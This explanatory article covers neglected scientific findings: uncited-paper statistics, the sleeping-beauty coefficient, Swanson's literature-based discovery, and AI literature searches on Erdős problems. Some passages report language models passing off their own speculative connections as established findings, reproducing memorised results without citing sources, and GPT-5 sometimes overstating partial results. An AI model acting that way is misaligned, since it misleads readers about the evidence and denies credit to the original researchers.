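# AI and neglected scientific literature: the benefits and risks of recovering forgotten findings

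## What makes a scientific finding neglected, and how common is it?

A neglected finding is a published result, of any quality, that few of the people who could use it know about. It may be a theorem, a measurement, a drug reaction in a single patient, or an experiment that failed for an interesting reason. The classic case is Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in plants, which appeared in 1865 but went unrecognised by other scientists for 34 years. Researchers with ignored papers have since compared themselves to Mendel. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) named this complaint the "Mendel syndrome" and set out to check how often it is justified.

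The old problem of neglected findings is newly interesting because AI systems can now search, translate and compare more papers than any person could read. How much they help depends on why people missed a finding. For example, translation software can't help people find a Portuguese thesis whose only copy is a typescript in a basement.

Most of the evidence on neglect comes from citations, the references that one paper makes to another. Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index made them easy to count from the 1960s on. Citations are only a rough guide to neglect, since people use some papers without citing them and cite others they haven't read carefully.

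### Why people miss published results

Some papers go without citations because they are bad. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a survey of articles from 2014 in 250 "predatory" journals, which publish for money without proper peer review. Six in ten had no citations. (Whether neglected work is in general less reliable than famous work is a separate question.)

A sound result can also be overlooked because of where it was published. In 1990, the average member of the Association of Research Libraries held about 27,000 of the more than 100,000 journals then in print, according to a *Science* news story that Garfield (1998) criticized on other grounds in *I Had a Dream ... about Uncitedness*. A paper in a journal the library didn't hold could reach only readers who already knew to ask for it. Doctoral theses are even harder to find, because a university library may hold the only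 copy.

Work in languages other than English is easily missed, both by readers and by people who count citations. *Myth busted* (Harzing, 2025) takes six active management researchers, all of them French, German or Brazilian, and compares them with leading academics at the University of Melbourne. The six had very respectable records in Google Scholar, which covers a wide range of publications, but were almost completely invisible in Scopus and the Web of Science, the two databases on which most citation studies rest. Harzing admits that six people is a very small sample, but another of her counts points the same way. Among some 4,000 management articles from 2020, she found 115 of five pages or more that still had no citations in September 2025, and 74 of those came from journals published outside the English-speaking countries. Part of this is an artefact, because the articles that would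 cite them tend to appear in the same unindexed journals. Someone who relies on these databases therefore misses both the work and the signs that anybody else found it useful. Neither comparison measures how many useful results an English-only reader would miss.

Search engines can't find text that exists only on paper. A paywall hides less, since the title and abstract usually remain visible while the methods and tables do not. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) compared free and paywalled journal articles in six broad disciplines. The free share rose from 32% to 55% over the period. By early 2023, free medical articles from 2011 had averaged over 33 citations, compared with about 16 for paywalled ones. Outside medicine and the life sciences, older free papers were hardly more likely than paywalled ones to have been cited at least once, and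 recent free papers in social science were less likely. Authors may also choose to make their better papers free, so the medical gap probably overstates how much the paywall itself reduces citations.

Differences in vocabulary are a harder barrier, because they remain even when every text is free and online. Two fields can study the same thing under different names, so a chemist searching with chemistry terms can miss a physiologist's paper on the same subject. The information scientist Don Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that published papers together imply but nobody has drawn. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) reports a study by the data scientist Raul Rodriguez-Esteban, who found that biomedical researchers mostly combine facts from closely related subfields rather than distant ones.

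Some neglected findings are side remarks, such as a lemma in an appendix, an odd reading in a footnote, or an unrelated observation on the last page. The title and abstract do not mention them, so a search of titles and abstracts cannot find them. Citation counts do not reveal them either, because citations are counted for the whole paper, and a paper with a thousand citations can contain a neglected finding.

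Reading habits make neglect worse. *Citation Amnesia* (2025), an analysis of about 240 million papers, found that many fields, including psychology and computer science, now cite older work markedly less than they once did. The growing number of new papers does not seem to be the direct cause.

Some findings became famous late because the tools and ideas needed to use them did not exist earlier. In 1962, Osamu Shimomura first reported green fluorescent protein, which he had found in a jellyfish. By his own account, he knew of no use for it. In the 1990s, after other researchers had cloned its gene, Martin Chalfie had the idea of making bacteria and worms produce the protein, and it became a routine marker in cell biology. A better search engine in 1970 would have changed little, because researchers had neither the tools to clone the gene nor Chalfie's idea for using it.

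### How many papers have no citations?

Two figures circulate widely, 55% and 90%, and both mislead.

The 55% figure comes from the 1990 *Science* story by the journalist David Hamilton. David Pendlebury, an analyst at the company that ran the citation index, had checked whether items published in the indexed journals from 1981 to 1985 were cited within five years. His count was correct, but it included meeting abstracts, editorials, obituaries and letters as well as research articles. A second story gave the uncited shares for items from 1984 as 47.4% in the sciences, 74.7% in the social sciences and 98.0% in the arts and humanities. Pendlebury then wrote to the journal, in a letter that Garfield reprinted, that minor items such as abstracts and letters made up 27% of the science index, 48% of the social science index and 69% of the humanities index. For research articles alone, the uncited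 shares fell to 22.4%, 48.0% and 93.1%. Even these figures do not show how many articles are never cited, because the count stopped at the end of 1988, and in the humanities it left out books, where much of the important work appears.

The 90% figure has less support. It appeared in the opening paragraph of a 2007 magazine article on citation analysis. In a 2014 post for the London School of Economics (LSE) blog, Dahlia Remler reported that she had looked for the supporting research but found no study with a result that high. She wrote to the article's author, who replied that the magazine's editor had written that paragraph and, if he remembered correctly, had heard the number at a lecture.

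Harzing traced what happened to these numbers and to the attempts to correct them. In a sample of 20 recent papers that cite Hamilton's stories, half give the impression that most research goes uncited. The Web of Science lists 55 citations to the correction by Garfield, the founder of citation indexing. Of the 52 that Harzing could check, 41 actually cited a different article by Garfield, and only five passed on his point. His correction was accurate, but so few papers passed it on that it is arguably a neglected finding itself.

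*Zero Impact* (Nicolaisen and Frandsen, 2019) has better numbers. It covers 29.5 million documents from 1996 to 2015 in seven subject areas. About a quarter of them had no citations in Scopus in December 2018. The table gives the uncited share by area, for all included document types together and for two types separately.

| Subject area | All documents | Journal articles | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
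| Arts and humanities | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Engineering | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Social sciences | 29% | 22% | 44% |
| Computer science | 27% | 16% | 33% |
| Medicine | 23% | 18% | 36% |
| Mathematics | 22% | 16% | 35% |
| Physics and astronomy | 19% | 11% | 51% |

Time since publication matters as much as field. An article from 2015 had about three years to attract a citation, while one from 1996 had more than twenty. When Nicolaisen and Frandsen look only at articles from 1996 to 2000, the humanities and social sciences drop from the top of the list to the middle. Narrower specialities differ far more than these broad areas. A Times Higher Education analysis of Scopus data found that 3% of 2012 publications in catalysis still had no citations by 2017, against almost 77% in the visual and performing arts. This is partly because scholars in fields such as literary theory often try out an argument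 in an article and then put the final version in a book, which their colleagues cite instead.

A paper without citations may still have plenty of readers. *Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) argues that some papers will inevitably go uncited because citations come in whole numbers. If every paper in a batch is equally good and can expect two citations, and citations arrive at random, about 13.5% will get none. Harzing mentions the discovery of a plant, the nodding club-moss, which went into plant atlases and online databases. The paper reporting it had no citations until its author used it as an example of what is wrong with citation analysis.

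### Sleeping beauties

A sleeping beauty is a paper that receives few citations for years and then suddenly receives many. Van Raan, who coined the term, looked for papers that averaged at most two citations a year for five to ten years and then collected more than twenty over the next four. He found that 359 of about a million articles from 1988 met these criteria after a ten-year sleep, and 48 of those had received no more than one citation a year during that time. With looser criteria he put the number at 100 to 1,000 a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of scientific publications, though later accounts tend to cite only the lower figure.

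Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist L. J. Romans, which by his count had no citations in its first ten years. Joseph Polchinski then found the same phenomenon independently, and the two results were connected only because a colleague of Polchinski's remembered the earlier paper. The colleague probably remembered it because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara.

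Van Raan's thresholds were his own choice, and other thresholds would have given other counts. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, did away with thresholds. They draw a straight line on a graph of a paper's yearly citations, from the year of publication to the year of its peak, and add up how far the paper falls short of that line. The result is the beauty coefficient, B:

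$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{h_t - c_t}{\max(1,\, c_t)}, \qquad \text{where} \quad h_t = c_0 + \frac{t}{t_m}\,(c_{t_m} - c_0)$$

Here c_t is the number of citations the paper received t years after publication, and t_m is the year of the peak. h_t is the height of the line in year t, so the numerator is that year's shortfall. The denominator shrinks the shortfall in any year when the paper had more than one citation, and avoids division by zero when it had none.

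A paper with yearly citation counts of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 peaks in year 4, so its line rises by 2 a year from 0 to 8. The shortfalls are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, the denominator is 1 in every year before the peak, and B = 12. A paper with counts of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 lies on its line and has B = 0. If citations rise quickly and then level off, the counts lie above the line and B is negative. If a paper has no citations before its peak, the sum reduces to c_tm × (t_m − 1)/2. A peak of 100 citations in year 50, with none before, therefore gives B = 2,450. That is close to the actual score of 2,258 for the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete.

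Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, spanning more than a century. The scores run continuously from below zero to 11,600, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, originally in German, has the highest score, and its citations rose sharply only around 2002. Chance does not seem to explain such high scores. When the researchers randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers, keeping their order in time, the highest B was 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) still uses a version of the measure.

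It is easy to exaggerate how far this overturns the earlier estimate. Works in Progress writes that the 2015 study raised the share of sleeping beauties at least a hundredfold, but any such share depends on a cut-off, which B is designed to avoid. Van Raan had himself described a continuous distribution. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, call the phenomenon rare and Ke and colleagues call it unexceptional, but much of the disagreement is about where to set the cut-off.

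For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. Barriers between fields could explain this by hiding useful work, but it could also be that outsiders had no use for the paper until their own subject changed. Citation data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

A high B also doesn't prove that a finding was forgotten. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper scores 3,978, with an awakening in 2002. It describes what became principal component analysis, a method for summarising many variables in a few. By 2002, according to Works in Progress, every basic statistics course taught the method. People had been using it all along without citing Pearson.

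Even a real awakening may owe little to the paper's merits. Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition had about ten citations by 2004. *Forsaking your own* (2025), by Tariq Ahmad Mir and Marcel Ausloos, traces its revival to a 2004 paper by van Raan, who had not cited Garfield's article. Of the 187 citations that followed, 141 came from papers that also cited van Raan. A commentary on the study, *The man who studied delayed recognition, and then suffered it* (2026), attributes the revival to luck, which seems right.

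Most ignored papers stay ignored. The 2015 study covered 22 million papers with at least one citation, leaving out another 12.8 million in the same database that had none. Filippo Radicchi, who co-wrote the study, warned scientists not to count on late recognition. He told *Nature* that if a paper is still uncited after ten years, "my guess is it will continue to have zero citations forever" (Cressey, 2015, *‘Sleeping beauty’ papers slumber for decades*). *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance of becoming a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years.

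Nobody knows how many of the other 999 papers deserved more attention. Every known sleeping beauty was eventually noticed, and citation data cannot distinguish a useful result that nobody has noticed from a useless one. The uncited rates and B scores describe the attention that papers received, so they do not show how many useful findings remain overlooked.

### Language models, retrieval and research agents

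To find out, someone would have to read the papers, and AI can help with that. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read and write ordinary language. It may answer questions about the scientific literature by recall from training, without looking anything up. Such an answer can draw on very obscure papers, but it may come with no source, or with one that does not exist. With retrieval, the system looks up documents when asked and the model answers from them, so a reader can check the answer against the text. Many retrieval systems match passages by meaning as well as by exact words, which helps when two fields use different terms. A research agent is a language model that searches, reads and checks many times by itself. It can open a paper, follow the references, try a synonym or another language, and read the appendix that a human reader would skip.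 It still cannot read a thesis that nobody has scanned, or a paywalled article that its operator has not paid for.

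## How can a computer find what no reader has noticed?

A search tool can recover a finding that somebody wrote down, but some useful conclusions are not in any one paper. If one paper reports that a food lowers some quantity in the blood, and another reports that patients with a certain disease have too much of it, the two together suggest a treatment, even if nobody has read both. This would be an example of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. Literature-based discovery is the attempt to find such conclusions systematically, by connecting results from separate bodies of published work.

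A great many connections between published findings have probably gone unnoticed. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, point out that scientists cope with the growth of science by splitting into specialties, each small enough for its members to follow. As a result, the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the literature. They call this a "combinatorial explosion" and suggest that it may matter more than the number of papers.

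### The ABC model

Swanson described the pattern with three letters. A is something people can change, such as a diet or a drug. C is a disease, and B is a bodily condition that appears in papers about A and in papers about C. If one group of papers reports that A affects B, and another reports that B affects C, then A may affect C. The hypothesis is new if nobody has published it. To judge whether it was new, Swanson and Smalheiser checked that neither group of papers cited the other and that other papers seldom or never cited the two together. They accepted that somebody might still have had the idea without publishing it.

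The best-known example connects dietary fish oil (A) with Raynaud's syndrome (C), in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson published it in 1986 after going through the titles of the two literatures by hand. Papers on fish oil reported that one of its ingredients, eicosapentaenoic acid, makes blood less viscous and platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. In his 1987 account, Swanson compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. One person could have read all 59 in a few days, but nobody had a reason to read both groups.

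The direction of each link matters. In *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) reverse both links when they retell the case, associating Raynaud's with thin blood and fish oil with thick blood. The conclusion still looks right because the two mistakes cancel out, but a single reversal would change it. A substance that thickened the blood would probably be bad for these patients, yet "blood viscosity" would connect it to Raynaud's just as well, so a program that looks only for shared words cannot distinguish a possible remedy from a possible cause.

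Even if the effects run in the right directions, the argument doesn't prove that fish oil helps. Viscous blood might result from Raynaud's without contributing to the attacks, or a tolerable dose of fish oil might thin the blood too little to help. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that the aim was to draw attention to a connection that might be worth investigating.

In this case, researchers at Albany Medical College soon investigated. They reported a trial in 1988 and published it in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. Everyone took olive oil for the last five weeks. The patients were tested at the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks. Each test measured blood flow in a finger,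 in room air and in water baths as cold as 10°C, and timed how long an attack took to begin.

In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. The benefit was in primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease. Among patients with this form who had an attack in the first test, five of the 11 on fish oil had none at the six- or twelve-week visit, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. The researchers found no such benefit in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies other diseases.

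Swanson presented the trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989). He quoted the 1988 summary, which referred to Raynaud's patients in general, but the full paper limits the benefit to the primary form. The groups were also very small. The paper gives p = 0.05 for the difference between five of 11 and one of nine, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives about 0.16. The Albany researchers also had their own reason for trying fish oil, which was that it improves how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. The trial agrees with Swanson's prediction, but it is weak evidence that his method works in general.

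Swanson's second case, from 1988, used many weak links instead of a few. He found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a slow wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine attacks. Researchers had also used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, which other papers associated with migraine. By 1996, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took supplements. This is better support than fish oil received, but the count combines two results. Patients can be low in magnesium without supplements helping them. Swanson and Smalheiser also don't report how many groups tested for these results and found neither.

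Smalheiser and Swanson had published seven such cases by 1996, and not all of them proposed treatments. Some evidence already suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. But they found an indirect link suggesting that the drug could make patients' thinking worse, and they alerted neuroscientists to it.

### From reading titles to Arrowsmith

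Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to do the tedious part of this work. The user runs two title searches, one for A and one for C, in MEDLINE, a medical database that then held about eight million records. Arrowsmith lists the words that occur in both sets of titles and removes any on a list of about 5,000 uninformative words. For each remaining word, it shows the titles from each set that contain it, so the user can judge whether they form an argument. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this judgment needed a subject expert, because the ambiguities of ordinary language made it hard to automate.

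This is called closed discovery. The user already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for the Bs that could explain how. In open discovery, the user has only A and looks for both B and C. A program might collect every title that contains "fish oil", pick out frequent terms, such as "blood viscosity", and search for each one. It then removes any diseases that papers already connect with fish oil, and the diseases that remain are the candidates. Open discovery also works in reverse, from a disease to possible treatments, and Arrowsmith has a separate function for this.

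### Why there are too many candidates

Open discovery quickly produces more candidates than anyone can read. If papers connect fish oil with 50 bodily effects, and each effect with 40 diseases, there are 50 × 40 = 2,000 paths from fish oil to a disease. If each path passes through two effects instead of one, and each effect leads to 50 others, there are 50 × 50 × 40 = 100,000. The problem is worse without a fixed starting point, because any two topics could be paired. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n topics, so 10 topics make 45 pairs and 1,000 topics make 499,500.

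Real searches run into the same problem. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) mentions one that was limited to 35 compounds from *Xanthium*, a plant genus, and three types of diabetes. It produced 2,740,314 paths, or about 26,000 for each combination of compound and diabetes type. Checking them all at one path a minute, day and night, would take more than five years.

Most of the work in literature-based discovery is therefore filtering and ranking. The simplest rankings count words. A common score, tf × idf, favours linking terms that are frequent in the papers about A but rare elsewhere:

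$$\text{score}(b) = tf_b \times \ln\frac{N}{df_b}$$

Here tf_b is the number of times term b occurs in the papers about A, N is the number of papers in the database, and df_b is the number of those N papers that contain b. Suppose 9,000 papers in a database of 10,000 contain the word "patient" and 100 contain "blood viscosity". If "patient" occurs 300 times in the papers about A, it scores 300 × ln(10,000/9,000), or about 31.6. "Blood viscosity" needs only seven occurrences to score higher, with 7 × ln(10,000/100), or about 32.2.

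Scores like this are easy to compute, but Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye note in *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery* (2017) that frequency measures tend to miss connections that run through uncommon terms. Other systems look only for connections between certain kinds of things, such as a drug and a disease. Some use stated relations, such as "X treats Y" or "X stimulates Y", instead of shared words. They may store these relations in a knowledge graph, where things are points and relations are the lines between them, and train a neural network to predict which lines are missing.

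Stated relations solve the problem of direction, but a program has to extract them correctly, and a relation it misses can't form part of any path. SemRep, a widely used program, extracts relations using rules. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* cites an evaluation in which SemRep found only 42% of the relations in a test collection, even after the evaluators had allowed for flaws in the test.

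It is also unclear which hypotheses a ranking should put first. In an essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. Similar steroids may well help too, but researchers don't need a computer to suggest that. In general, the further a hypothesis is from what people already know, the more surprising it is and the less likely it is to be true. Smalheiser and colleagues propose asking researchers to rate hypotheses as interesting or not, and training a system on the ratings.

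More than three decades after the fish-oil paper, the practical results were modest. By one count, the main research groups had produced roughly 25 specific hypotheses, and experiments had confirmed some of them. Most medical researchers did not use the tools.

### Testing predictions against later papers

A simple test of a new system is whether it can rediscover the fish-oil or magnesium connection from papers published before Swanson's. But few such cases are well documented, and the testers already know the answers. Sebastian and colleagues describe a replication of the magnesium case in which the researchers removed several highly ranked linking terms because they knew these would not lead to magnesium, something they could not have known if they had been looking for an unknown treatment.

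Time-slicing allows much larger tests. Researchers choose a cut-off date, give the system only papers published before it, and count how many of the proposed links appear in later papers. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* gave its system papers from January and February 2023, then checked the system's proposals against papers published from March 2023 to the end of 2024.

The weakness of time-slicing is that it rewards a system for predicting what people soon published anyway. The researchers who published a link may already have been working on it, in which case the prediction would have helped them little. A true link that nobody publishes during the test period counts as an error, just like a false one. If the first trial of fish oil had taken place in 2006, Swanson's hypothesis would have failed a ten-year test. This is a serious problem for neglected findings, because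 the longer a connection goes unnoticed, the more likely the test is to mark it as wrong. Developers who tune a system to do well on such tests may make it good at predicting where researchers are already heading.

A link that does appear in a later paper may also be false, because the paper is wrong or because the software that reads it extracted a relation the paper doesn't state.

### Finding connections without a linking term

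Some methods skip the linking term altogether. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, which a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if no text ever uses them together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

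Real embeddings use many numbers for each word, but two are enough for an example. If "thermoelectric" has the vector (4, 3) and a material X has (8, 6), the two vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. A material Y with the vector (0, 5) has a cosine of 15/25 = 0.6 with "thermoelectric". X is therefore the better candidate for a thermoelectric material, one that turns heat into electricity, even if no paper mentions X and thermoelectricity together.

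In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory applied this method to the abstracts of materials science papers. The program learned only from how words occur together, without a periodic table or any other explicit chemistry. According to Smalheiser and colleagues, the vectors still captured complex relationships between materials, and the method could recommend materials for new uses long before researchers discovered those uses. However, the test measured success by what researchers later discovered, so it has the same weakness as other time-slicing tests.

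With embeddings, researchers also have to work out the reason for each suggestion, because a high cosine means only that scientists write about the two things in similar ways. Earlier vector methods did not always do better than linking terms. A 1998 attempt had difficulty getting from Raynaud's to fish oil, and a later method did better only when users guided the search with terms such as "platelet".

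### What language models add

Most of these systems read only titles and abstracts. Kastrin and colleagues note that abstracts often omit context that a complex hypothesis may depend on. A language model can read the full text, including details such as whether a treatment worked in only one group of patients. It can also translate as it reads. Earlier researchers had to build a special system, Influence Search, to combine relations from papers in English and Portuguese.

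Language models are also better at matching the same idea across different vocabularies. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026) review 34 peer-reviewed papers on searching for and screening literature in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*. In a system called SemRank, a language model lists the scientific concepts in each paper and in the user's question, and the search compares those concepts as well as the text. LITERAS divides the work among four agents, which plan keywords, search the medical database PubMed, filter the results, and repeat the search if too few articles pass. It is hard to say how much such designs improve on ordinary search, because four of the 14 papers on core search and recommendation report no formal measurement of how well the search itself worked.

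A language model can also extract relations, as SemRep does. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* tested this on four known cases, including fish oil and magnesium. In the fish-oil case, the language model extracted useful relations from 519 of the 1,472 abstracts from 1960 to 1985, and SemRep from 430. The language model's relations were enough to recover all four discoveries, with fewer candidates to sort through. Fewer than 1% of the relations from the two programs matched exactly. Part of the difference was wording, such as "salivary secretion" versus "secretion of saliva", but the language model also tended to name more specific things. The candidates a researcher sees therefore depend heavily on which program extracted the relations.

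The largest change is that a language model can attempt the inference itself. Arrowsmith could only put titles side by side, while a language model can read both groups of papers and consider whether the effects point in the right direction, the dose is realistic, and any other paper contradicts the idea. In early studies cited by *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery*, models asked directly for hidden connections gave shallow answers and often fell back on well-established knowledge. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. But *FIG-MAC* (2026), which describes a system for generating hypotheses, still lists biased retrieval and poor selection of evidence among the possible problems of this approach.

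A better inference is still a hypothesis that somebody has to test. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also design and run experiments and revise their hypotheses based on the results.

### Finding, connecting and reproducing

Arrowsmith showed the titles on the screen, so users could see where a suggestion came from. A language model asked whether any change of diet could help with Raynaud's syndrome might also suggest fish oil, but it could have reached that correct answer in several ways that look the same from the outside.

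The model may have looked up the Albany trial and reported the result stated in the paper. The answer is useful to anyone who had not heard of the trial, even though it is not new to science. The reader can also check it against the paper.

With only the papers that Swanson had, the model could instead have connected their separate results on blood viscosity and platelets. The reader can check each step, but the conclusion needs its own test, as Swanson's did.

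The model may also have learned about fish oil from Swanson's paper or the trial during training and repeated the result without citing its source, which is subconscious plagiarism. The suggestion may be just as useful to a patient, but the people who did the work get no credit. Without a citation, the reader cannot see what evidence there is and can easily mistake the suggestion for a new connection.

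Disputes about AI discoveries often depend on whether the model found a stated result or made the connection itself. Examples include the searches for solutions to the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems and the drug candidates from the research systems Co-Scientist and Robin. A record of the documents a model opened can show that it found a stated result, but cannot show that it made a connection itself, because the record does not include what the model learned in training. Searching for an earlier publication helps, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a result is new, since the earlier result could be in a footnote or an unscanned thesis.

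Time-slicing has the same problem when the system contains a language model. If the model's training text includes papers from after the cut-off date, it may reproduce the answers it is supposed to predict. The only sure remedy is a model trained entirely on text from before that date.

Tests of search can also end up measuring memory instead. Adamidi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard to reproduce the reference lists of published reviews. The chatbots answered from memory without searching any database, so their scores measure how much their lists overlapped with the real ones, not how well they could search.

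Models can also make the opposite mistake and report a connection of their own as an established finding. In *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery*, researchers asked a model whether there was a known direct connection between anticonvulsant drugs and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The model said there was, but its explanation, that the drugs can affect metabolism, only gave a reason to investigate whether the two were connected.

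## What happened when AI looked for forgotten solutions in mathematics?

Mathematics is a good place to test whether AI can recover neglected findings, because an expert can read an old proof and decide whether it answers the question. The clearest tests have used the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and left unsolved questions in many places. The solutions are scattered too, and some are in papers whose authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had posed the problem.

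Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these questions in an online database, Erdős Problems. At the end of October 2025 it had 1,105 entries and listed 685 of them as open. The database calls a problem open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, whereas mathematicians usually use the word for a problem that nobody has solved. He warns on the site that he may have missed papers, and asks readers to search for themselves before they put serious effort into a problem.

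Mathematicians can lose time on problems that have already been solved. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) recount in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that Mehtaab Sawhney, now at Columbia University, worked on Erdős problem #490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title generic enough to fit many other papers.

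### The GPT-5 search

In the autumn of 2025, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI and Harvard, tried OpenAI's language model GPT-5 on problem #339. The problem comes from a 100-page paper that lists many others and has about 700 citations, so a person would need a long time to find the relevant citing papers. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, found a published solution on the first attempt, given only a screenshot of the problem's page.

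Sawhney and Sellke then searched for solutions to every problem listed as open. They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look on the internet for a solution or partial progress, even though the website listed the problem as open. The instructions were the same for every problem and included no mathematical hints. They ran many of these searches in parallel and used GPT-5 to filter the answers.

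Using GPT-5, Sawhney and Sellke found earlier solutions to ten problems (for one of them, only to part of the problem) and notable partial progress on ten more. The references were generally accurate and easy to check. They saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial results.

The solution to Problem #1043 was well hidden. The problem concerns polynomials in complex numbers, which can be plotted as points in a plane. Each polynomial whose highest power has coefficient 1, such as z² − 1, defines a region made up of every point z where the polynomial's value has size at most 1. For the polynomial z, the region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on any straight line has length 2. For z² − 1, the region is a figure of eight about 2.83 wide and 1 high, so its shadow on a vertical line has length 1. In 1958, Erdős and two co-authors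 asked whether every such region has a shadow of length 2 or less in at least one direction.

Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no, in a brief remark between two theorems. He started from a five-armed star whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction, and used an approximation theorem to get a polynomial whose region also has that property. He had done most of the work on the star in an earlier paper, written in German. The 1961 paper solved several problems from the 1958 list, but this solution was so inconspicuous that even the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, missed it. GPT-5 found the remark, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

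Other results in the 1961 paper were easy to miss too. According to a copy of Bloom's database, a mathematician named Huang proved one of them again in 2025 without knowing of Pommerenke's work.

The difficulty with problem #515 was vocabulary. The problem concerns entire functions, such as polynomials and the exponential function, which are smooth across the whole complex plane. Erdős asked whether, for every entire function f that isn't a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which f becomes large so quickly that the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. For the exponential function, the positive real axis works, because the integral of e^(−λx) from 0 to infinity is 1/λ. For a general entire function, it isn't obvious that any path works.

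A 1984 paper by Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman proves that one always does, but it never mentions Erdős or his problem. It is about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around it. The logarithm of |f| is one of these functions. If F = log|f|, then

$$e^{-\lambda F(z)} = |f(z)|^{-\lambda},$$

so a theorem about integrals of the left side also answers Erdős's question about the right side. A search for his wording would probably miss the paper, because the paper doesn't use it.

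Sawhney and Sellke also needed to check which definition of "subharmonic" the paper used, because some definitions might not allow log|f| to fall to minus infinity where f is zero. GPT-5 pointed them to the relevant passages. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection to Erdős's problem on page 27.

Some search results also needed a short argument from the model. For #750, GPT-5 found a theorem guaranteeing that one can split almost all the points of certain networks into two sides, with no links within either side. Erdős had asked for one set of nearly half the points with no links inside it. The larger side is such a set. GPT-5 added this easy step unprompted, which a search engine would not have done.

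### How old solutions were announced as new

Sellke's first public summary, in October 2025, carefully described ten problems as "listed as open" and mentioned significant partial progress on eleven others (ten in the later paper), as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been "open for decades".

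Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes his explanation that GPT-5 had found references he didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The paper published in November, which Weil co-wrote, presented the ten solutions as results of a literature search.

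The false claim also drew attention away from a useful result. Bloom wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already impressive and that nobody needed to describe it as something else.

### Google DeepMind's Aletheia study

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind tried Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on the problems in the database. Aletheia could either find an existing solution or work one out. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes, which is unusual in this field.

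| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
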